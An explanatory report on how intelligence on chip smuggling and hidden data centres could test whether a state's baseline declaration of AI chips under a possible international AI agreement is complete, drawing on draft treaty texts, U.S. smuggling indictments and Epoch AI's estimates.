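# Intelligence information in judging whether a national declaration of AI chips is complete

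## What a baseline chip declaration is and why it needs outside checks

AI chips are processors designed to do the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications that artificial intelligence requires. The best known are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google's TPUs do similar work. Developers put thousands of these chips together in data centres, first to train an AI model and then to run it for users. A government that wants to limit AI development can count the chips, because they are expensive physical objects that need a building, a power supply and a cooling system. Finished models are harder to count, because a model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate.

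An agreement between states to limit AI computing would probably begin with a baseline declaration, in which each state first officially lists the AI chips it holds and where they are. The other states would measure later changes against this list. Arms control has often started this way. The naval powers that signed the Washington Treaty of 1922 handed over inventories of their large warships, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. But a state that means to cheat can leave some of its chips off the list, and inspectors who visit the listed sites will not find them. Whether anyone notices depends largely on what foreign intelligence services know about smuggling, covert purchases and hidden sites, and on whether they are willing to share it.

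### What a state would declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty with the most detailed text for such a declaration. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, each party has 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit a register of its chip clusters. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, any serial numbers or other identifiers, and the connections between the chips. The party then updates the register at least every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

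Chips differ in speed, so the draft counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at a standard precision; a chip twice as fast counts as two. The duty to declare begins above 16 units, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That threshold comes from the draft's limit of 10^24 operations for training a single model. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed in a faster low-precision mode would take two years to reach that limit, while a thousand would take less than twelve days.

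*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, uses a higher threshold than the draft treaty. It covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly because a much lower threshold might intrude on consumer hardware. The threshold determines what counts as an omission. If a university forgets to report a room with fifty H100s in it, the state's declaration is incomplete under the draft treaty but not under the higher threshold.

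Baker and colleagues also separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Declarations of use would cover models, data and code, which are an AI company's core secrets. A baseline declaration is a declaration of ownership and reveals less, although an enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets. They doubt that this risk would rule out an agreement, since Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

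### Correct is not the same as complete

A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspection is a good way to check correctness but a poor way to check completeness.

Suppose a state declares 40 sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each, 200,000 in all. Inspectors visit every site, open the racks, read the serial numbers and find no errors. If the state also kept 10,000 H100-equivalents in a converted warehouse that it did not list, the inspectors would report exactly the same figures. Inspecting the declared sites can therefore show that the declaration is correct about those sites, but not that it is complete, and recounting the chips there would not help. The undeclared chips would equal only 5% of the declared total, but they could reach the draft treaty's training limit in little more than a day.

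An error at one of the 40 sites would have been informative, because a state that lies about one thing may be lying about others. A clean result is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a state that cheats carefully has good reason to make sure its declared sites match its declaration.

Baker and colleagues make the same point by noting that a violator will choose the route on which discovery is least likely, so the chance that a whole system of checks catches a violation is roughly the chance on that route. If inspectors would catch 99 per cent of cheating at declared sites but the parties would discover only 20 per cent of hidden sites, the system would catch a violation about 20 per cent of the time. Money spent on improving inspections at declared sites is wasted until the parties get better at finding hidden ones. Undeclared chips can also be hidden inside a known data centre. Baker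 and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which a thorough inspector at least has a chance of finding the chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state can prove it has something by showing it, but needs a great deal of evidence of different kinds to prove it does not have something. The paper sees the problem as somewhat easier for computing power because it is finite. If sales records show that 215,000 H100-equivalents entered the country and inspectors have counted 200,000, then 15,000 remain unexplained, and that is the most that can be hidden. But this limit holds only if the records are complete, and they omit smuggled chips and chips from any factory that nobody outside the country knows about.

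Records are also at their worst when the baseline is declared. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so monitors could track new chips from the factory. But millions of older chips were already in the world when they wrote, and they knew of no central effort to track them. Inspectors cannot search everywhere, so they need information about where to look. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips, and a state could hide chips in a building that looks like something else.

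### What Iraq taught the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use, learned in Iraq that checking declared material can miss undeclared activity. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. For years, inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, chiefly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. Within months, and with help from American intelligence, they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Parts of it had been running at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover.

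The declared material had been where Iraq said it was. The agency had properly checked that what Iraq declared was correct, but the programme that mattered was not in the declaration. The agency's legal mandate already covered all nuclear material in a country, but its routine work relied on what the state chose to report. After 1991 it began to look for what was missing from declarations and to make more use of outside information. North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, was an early test of this approach. In 1997 the agency's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors visit more places in search of undeclared material. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own draft. Outside information could also mislead, as it did in 2003, when the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

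Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. Verifying chip declarations would probably depend on such agencies even more. Nuclear material gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can wipe off surfaces and send to a laboratory. AI chips leave no such residue once removed, and from any distance a room of them is hard to tell from a room of ordinary computers.

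### Where matters stood in December 2026

No agreement in force in December 2026 obliged a state to declare its AI chips. Governments had acted on a related problem. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported in November that officials from ten countries, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. China was not one of the ten. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a treaty like the one they propose does not yet exist.

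There are, however, many proposals, and most of them rely on intelligence in some form. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight. Six include satellite surveillance to find hidden capacity, five include protection for whistleblowers, four include human intelligence and interviews, and only two include cyber or signals intelligence. The comparison also shows that the proposals do not examine whether these methods would still work as the amount of computing that matters shrinks and more actors can acquire that much.

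The four most detailed proposals disagree about how far states can rely on intelligence. Baker and colleagues make it one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others, though they call its effectiveness unclear and its results hard for third parties to check. Harack and colleagues say it lets states check independently that declarations are "correct and complete", which limits how much a state can cheat undetected. They do not think intelligence alone could police an agreement, mainly because outsiders cannot reliably see what computations run inside a rival's data centres. That objection applies to checking how a state uses its chips, and much less to checking whether a site exists.

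Scher and Thiergart are the most sceptical. They would have intelligence services look for undisclosed data centres, but they expect secret sites to be too easy to build, or to hide among other computers, for detection to be the "load-bearing" part of a system. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards. The draft treaty, of which Scher is also the first author, gives intelligence more weight and names the parties' own information gathering as a key source. Part of the difference depends on which chips are being considered. Tracking from the factory works for chips not yet made. To locate existing chips, Scher and Thiergart also rely on self-reporting, intelligence operations and whistleblowers, which they expect to be less reliable. A baseline declaration is almost entirely about existing chips, so checking it depends more on intelligence than their general verdict suggests.

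None of the four would give the international body its own spies. Baker and colleagues argue that states have spent decades building their intelligence services, and that an international agency allowed to spy would expose every member to a new risk.

### The kinds of intelligence, and the path from a tip to a finding

Human sources are people who secretly pass information to an intelligence service, such as an engineer at a hidden site or a clerk at a freight company. Signals collection intercepts communications, and cyber collection breaks into the computers that hold purchase orders and floor plans. Imagery from satellites and aircraft shows buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared images show waste heat. Financial tracing tracks payments, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes it as a way to spot chip rentals and the hiring of staff. Some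 informants come forward without being recruited by any service, and they may prefer to go to an international body.

Treaties have long legally protected part of this work. From SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010, American and Russian arms agreements authorised each side to use national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and signals collection) and forbade it to interfere with the other's. The draft treaty adopts this arrangement and adds cyber collection to the definition, but does not include human sources.

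Such information has to be assessed, shared and tested before it counts for anything. In the warehouse example, suppose an electrician tells a foreign intelligence service that he wired the hall for far more power than a warehouse needs. The service must decide how much his word should change its estimate, and whether an image or a shipping record supports his account. If it believes him, it reports to the political leadership, which decides whether to pass the report to the verification body, the international organisation that receives the declarations. If the leadership does so, the suspected state may work out that the electrician was the source. The verification body then has to test the report for itself, because the accuser may be wrong or have other motives, and compare it with the declaration and with trade records.

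The state concerned is then asked about the report. The draft treaty gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, another party can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site. The states that govern the agreement then decide whether there was a violation. A true report can fail at any of these steps. The service may doubt it, the government may withhold it to protect the electrician, or the inspectors may arrive after trucks have taken the chips away. Finding an empty hall would not clear the state, because the chips could be in another building that nobody has reported.

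## Intelligence on smuggled and covertly bought chips

An informant like the electrician can report on a hidden site only after construction starts, but the chips may leave traces months earlier, on their way into the country. These traces matter most for China. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips there, so a Chinese buyer who cannot get them legally has to use smugglers, and the chips are then missing from the sales records.

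A government may declare chips that were smuggled into its country. Reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Beijing could therefore list them in a baseline declaration. It might prefer not to, since a register with serial numbers would help American investigators trace the brokers. Evidence of smuggling shows only that a country has more chips than its trade records show, and its declaration has to account for the extra chips.

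Most of what the public knows about the routes comes from American criminal cases. By December 2026, courts had tested few of the allegations in the indictments. The cases are also a biased sample, because they cover only the smugglers who got caught. Still, they show in detail what a foreign intelligence service could have seen at each point on a route.

### The buyer and the front company

A smuggling route usually begins with a customer in China and a company outside China that can order chips without attracting attention. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to export Nvidia chips illegally to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the company never did any real-estate business, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Dennis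 (2026) reports in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* that the company received $3.89 million from China.

Company registers and bank transfers are the obvious sources of intelligence on smuggled and covertly bought chips. An investigator who finds millions of dollars flowing from China to an estate agent with no property deals has good evidence of who is paying, but not yet that any chips have moved.

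Payments can also give a rough idea of how many chips were bought. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives two more figures from the case: Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms between January and October 2024, and one order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. That is roughly $280,000 a server, so $176 million would pay for about 625 servers, or 5,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. This estimate doesn't account for Lui's profit or anything else the money bought, but it requires only bank records and one invoice.

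Sellers often see an order before anyone else does. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* concerns three men who allegedly tried to buy chips in California and send them to China through Thailand. According to The Daily Signal, which cites the criminal complaint, they tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities. By February 2024 the purchases had apparently fallen through. An order proves only that somebody wanted to buy the chips, so an intelligence service that had added those 600 servers to its estimate of China's holdings would have been too high by several thousand chips.

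### The first legal destination

The goods then go to a country where the sale is legal, or looks legal. The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian manufacturer that is not itself a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, names Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a manager at its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a firm in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. They say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and that Company-1 then took delivery in Southeast Asia and shipped them on to China.

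Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes, that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. News reports often describe the case as a $2.5 billion diversion, which goes further than the charges do. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

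A service with access to customs forms and the manufacturer's invoices could learn how many servers arrived at this first destination, and when, but those records would name the wrong final user. In a Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore and appeared valid when the goods left, because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Licence applications should produce more information about buyers, although smugglers can switch to a country not on the list.

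A better clue is whether the buyer could use what it bought. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had far too little capacity to store or run its servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment, adds that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that it had enough. A landlord, a power company or a satellite image of the supposed data centre could expose such a lease. That would prove that the servers are not at the address on the lease, but it would not prove that they are in China or show which city they are in.

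### Unmarked boxes and dummy servers

Smuggled goods tend to become hard to identify after their first destination. Company-1's shipping firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes. In Texas, according to Dennis, Alan Hao Hsu's shell company Hao Global sent Nvidia chips abroad as "adapter modules". Based on the plea deal in that case, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s as having probably reached China. Houston prosecutors also allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A smuggler could also take the chips out of the servers, and the servers' serial numbers could then no longer be used to trace the chips.

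Trade data is of little use for counting smuggled chips, and the best sources are the people who handle the boxes. A packer could tell an intelligence service what went into the unmarked boxes and how many left the building. A tracker hidden in the shipment could show where they went next. Prosecutors who can seize a smuggler's records may get an exact count. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. An intelligence service that had only the export papers might have estimated that all 130 servers entered China, or that none did.

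The alleged conspirators in the Supermicro case also had to hide that the servers were gone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they set up thousands of non-working replica servers in rented warehouses. Supermicro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, when the real ones had allegedly already gone. Prosecutors say Chang had arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

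An inspector who reads the sticker on a chip has not verified the chip itself. The registers that Scher and colleagues propose would list serial numbers, and after this case it seems unwise to accept a serial number that was not read from the working chip.

The replicas also show how two countries' declarations could be wrong by the same amount. Suppose a local company reported the 2,107 servers to the Southeast Asian state, which honestly declared them. Its declaration would be 2,107 servers too high, and if the real ones were in China and China left them out, China's would be 2,107 too low. A foreign service that discovered the replicas would know roughly how many real servers to look for elsewhere, but would still need someone to tell it where they were.

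### The final user

The brokers and their customers know the final delivery address. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them. An intelligence service that obtained those messages would learn both quantity and location, which sources earlier on the route cannot provide. It could do this by breaking into one participant's phone, or it could persuade a participant to talk. Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes, so the American authorities may now have a cooperating participant.

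Sellers occasionally see the final site too. Epoch AI quotes a report about a broker, known as William, who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. Buyers also leave records. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on such purchases in November.

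Prosecutors are often more specific about who the customers were than about where the servers went. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold his servers to the Chinese government. The U.S. Department of Justice added a Chinese national, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the Supermicro case on 8 December 2026 (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its customers. Some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to a prosecutor quoted in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that Shao used his own companies to hide who the real buyers were (*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, The Korea Times, 2026).

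A finding like this narrows the search, but a military contractor or ministry may use dozens of buildings, and even a correct delivery address can soon be out of date.

### From single cases to a national total

Nobody outside China knows how many chips have taken these routes. Epoch AI estimated the total up to the end of 2025 from two kinds of evidence. Diversion evidence comes from indictments and investigative journalism about chips leaving the legal supply chain. Resale evidence comes from the grey market inside China, where reporters have interviewed dealers and seen contracts and photographs of the goods. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so both kinds of evidence should lead to roughly the same total.

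Epoch AI lists allegations of diversion that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) make up almost nine-tenths of this. The evidence is stronger for the Supermicro entry, which is based on an indictment. For the Megaspeed entry, Epoch AI relied on a Bloomberg report that the company had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia catalogued at its sites, and it allows for anything from none to all of those 50,000 having gone to China. Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate buyers with different suppliers, but the December indictment links two of the Supermicro defendants to Megaspeed, so some servers may appear in both entries.

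Epoch AI then lowers the list's total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment changes the estimate more. Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have detected 25% of the smuggling, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and just under 190,000 at 80%.

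On the resale side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that customers obtain without a dealer.

Because so many inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the range. Epoch AI then takes a weighted average of the two sides, with more weight on diversion because those cases include specific quantities.

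| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion only | through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, with the earlier CNAS estimate | through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
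| CNAS | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |

The other two estimates come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and the newsletter ChinaTalk. They fit fairly well with Epoch AI's, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. The two sides of Epoch AI's own estimate also overlap, since five of the smaller alleged smugglers appear on both lists. Averaging the two sides produces a narrower range than either side alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

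Such an estimate can be a useful test of a declaration, within limits. Epoch AI's central figure would be about a third of all China's AI computing, which implies that legal imports and Chinese factories supplied roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If China had declared 1.3 million at the end of 2025, it would in effect have been claiming to hold no smuggled chips. Even at the low end of the range, 290,000 would be missing from the declaration, and other states would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

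If it had instead declared 1.7 million, that would include 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which is well within the range. No one could tell from the estimate whether the declaration was complete or left out a million. A government that had read the published figures could choose its number accordingly.

Part of a gap may also have an innocent explanation. Some chips will have failed since they arrived, and others will sit in clusters too small to declare. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. China would have to declare groups of that size under the draft treaty, but not under a threshold as high as the one Baker and colleagues use.

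The total also doesn't show where the chips are. The 660,000 H100-equivalents would be in about 2,200 places if they had all been shipped in lots of 300, but might be in only a dozen if a few large buyers had taken most of them. The estimate is the same in both cases, so inspectors can't use it to identify sites to visit.

### When the state's own service does the buying

The schemes in the indictments look commercial. Announcing the Supermicro charges, prosecutors said the aim was to "drive sales and generate revenues". In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, had also run a campaign for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. The newspaper said that a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, led the effort. It helped Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into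 the country, and gathered intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), which summarises the investigation, says the investigation's sources were serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. American officials also allege that the ministry spied on Nvidia's leadership. China has rejected the espionage allegations as "pure fabrication".

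Outsiders cannot easily check this account because it depends on officials, some of them from the country that imposed the restrictions. Chen has repeatedly called the campaign against Western technology restrictions an important responsibility of his agency, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026). His statements are consistent with the report, but a spy agency can work against export controls without smuggling. As Oreskovic notes, the *New York Times* added in December, again from American intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency, though this does not prove that the agency gave the orders.

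If the report is right, other states should interpret a gap in China's declaration differently. If private dealers smuggled the chips, the government may not know how many there are or who bought them. It could then honestly submit an incomplete declaration, and it could improve the figure by ordering dealers and data centres to register their chips. But if the government's own service arranged the purchases, the government can look up this information, so any omission of those chips is probably deliberate.

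The service could also help write a false declaration that looks right. By studying foreign supply chains, it could learn which shipments American companies have on record, and it could read indictments to see which routes investigators have found. China could then declare every chip that foreigners probably know about and leave out the others. If a foreign service found that the declaration matched its own files, that would be little evidence that the declaration was complete.

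Professional smugglers should be harder to catch, too. A trained intelligence officer would be less likely to buy servers through an estate agency with no history of property sales, or to relabel them in front of a camera. Fewer people would need to know the whole plan, and anyone who talked would face far worse than a prison term for customs fraud. But a central working group is vulnerable in a way that scattered dealers are not, because it needs to know what it has bought and who received it to run the programme. One source with access to that list could supply both the total and the addresses, which even a large number of freight clerks could not.

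Asking the suspected state for an explanation also becomes less useful. The government would presumably ask the agency that knew about the chips, so the answer would come from the organisation under suspicion. Evidence from outside the country is more useful because the agency has less control over it. In the Supermicro case, the manufacturer's sales records were in California, the payments went through banks in New York, and the replicas were in a warehouse in Southeast Asia. A Chinese agency could hide the building where the servers ended up much more easily than it could erase all this evidence.

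## Intelligence on hidden clusters

Even a well-hidden building needs people to wire it, cool it and run the machines, and a foreign intelligence service can try to reach those workers.

### What gives a cluster away

Scher and colleagues list AI researchers, data-centre operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors among the people who could reveal an undeclared site. A technician who installed the cooling knows where the building is and how much heat the system can remove, which limits how many chips can run there. A researcher may know exactly what the chips are doing but not where they are, because researchers usually work over a network.

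Suppliers remain a useful source of intelligence after a hidden data centre is built, because chips break and have to be repaired or replaced. Scher and colleagues propose that the parties monitor the chip repair trade as well as smugglers. They expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

Lenders may know about a site too. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported in November that a data centre in China had a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products. A company called Shuoyao had pledged the equipment as collateral for a $14 million loan, according to Stan's *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (2026). Lenders usually want to know what their collateral is and where it is kept, so loan papers could contain an address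 that the customs forms left out.

The value of intercepted communications is harder to assess from public evidence. Staff at a hidden site carry phones and write to contractors, but a careful operator can ban phones and bring data in on disks. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that concealment can suppress the signals that interception relies on, and gives no cluster size at which signals collection would stop working.

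Satellites can detect the cooling equipment of a large cluster, but a small cluster can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

### How detection falls with size

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method would be for checking another country's declaration, at six cluster sizes. The table shows their ratings for the methods closest to intelligence work, and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft treaty's training limit. A dash means they do not consider the method useful at that size.

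| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | Satellites and aircraft | Electricity monitoring | Human intelligence and interviews | Black-market monitoring | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | – | very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | very useful | very useful | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | somewhat useful | – | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
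| 100 | 117 days | – | – | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | – | – | somewhat useful | very useful | very useful |
| 1 | 32 years | – | – | – | – | – |

These ratings are the judgement of Scher and colleagues, not test results. For a government searching its own territory, they instead rate human intelligence and interviews as very useful for finding clusters as small as 100 H100-equivalents, and whistleblowers as only somewhat useful. A government can question any contractor in its own country, but international verifiers would probably get only a few interviews, as spot checks, so they depend more on people who come forward.

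The whistleblower ratings look too generous for small clusters. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which one or two people could install and run. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 92% if 500 people know and about 10% if 20 people know. The real chances are unknown, and they are not independent, since one arrest can silence everyone else, but whistleblowing must become less reliable as fewer people know about a site.

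*How to Catch a GPU* compares finding hidden chips with an agreement's two other tasks, tracking new chips and stopping the misuse of monitored ones. It concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become intractable as the number of chips needed for a violation shrinks. New chips come from a handful of factories, and inspectors can check monitored chips one at a time. But inspectors have no list of hidden chips to start from, and they have more places to search as the clusters get smaller. The paper cites estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A cluster of 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container.

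According to the paper, clusters that nobody tries to hide should mostly be detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to find below that. Its analysis does not rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is hiding them, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure depends on a single public analysis of satellite images, and intelligence services may do better, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

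The size of cluster that matters is also likely to fall, because developers need fewer chips to reach the same capability as training methods become more efficient. An agreement would then have to lower its threshold, and the parties would have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

### How many chips could be missing

*How to Catch a GPU* also gives a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed only to China as a whole, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could probably trace much of this remainder, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

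That bound is not very reassuring. If each missing chip were as fast as an H100, a million of them could in theory reach the draft treaty's limit in about 17 minutes. Probably no one has put them all in one place, and the figure covers the whole world, so the number in any one country may be far smaller. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) likewise reports that far more chips leave the factories than known data centres outside China can account for.

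The bound also assumes that a chip with a known owner is not hidden, which may be wrong. A company could have purchase records for 50,000 chips but keep 5,000 of them at an undisclosed address. Ownership records can also stop at the first buyer. In the Supermicro case, servers traced only to Company-1 would have counted as having a known owner even while they were allegedly in China. The figure of a million is therefore better read as the number of chips with no known owner than as a limit on how many a state could hide.

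### Why state projects leave so much to whistleblowers

A company that hides a cluster still needs customers and lenders, and its competitors may notice what it is buying. A government can avoid most of this exposure by putting the chips on a military base, where it controls who enters and can use its own contractors. Scher and colleagues doubt that states can gather much intelligence on what their rivals do inside military facilities. The people who work there still know about the chips, and even a project that tells each worker as little as possible needs many workers.

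Scher and colleagues also expect some of these people to want to talk. Governments would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already afraid of advanced AI, and engineers on a secret project might share that fear. This is plausible, but the most worried engineers may also be the least likely to take the job or pass the vetting.

The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report a violation in good faith, along with their families and close associates. It would forbid retaliation by dismissal, threats, prosecution or imprisonment, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. The verification body would run confidential channels that accept anonymous reports, and the parties would offer asylum and safe passage. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues included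 these rules because nuclear safeguards have no equivalent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not stop a government from retaliating against one of its own engineers for telling the IAEA about a secret plant.

In a closed state, this protection would depend on the government that the whistleblower had exposed. That government controls the police and the courts, so it can charge the whistleblower with an unrelated crime or stop them from leaving. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 American law that let in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, but a visa helps only someone who can leave, and parents and siblings who stay behind can still be punished. The council that would rule on any mistreatment would at first consist of the United States and China, so an accused government could be one of the judges.

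Another clause of the draft makes reporting to the verification body even riskier. The body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, so that each can make its own assessment. If a Chinese engineer reported that a certain hall on a certain base contained 8,000 chips, Chinese officials could use those details to work out who had sent the report, even without the engineer's name. The engineer might be safer going to a foreign government, which the draft also allows. That government would then have to decide whether to pass the information on.

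Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers. They acknowledge that states may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

### The accusation against DeepSeek

The best-documented public accusation about a hidden cluster concerns the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. In December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips are the generation after the H100, and the United States bans their export to China.

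The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a report that cited six people. They said the chips first went legally to data centres in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. Dealers then reportedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and reassembled them in China. The dealers were said to prefer servers with eight chips, which are easier to move.

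According to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, but that it looks into any report. DeepSeek did not respond.

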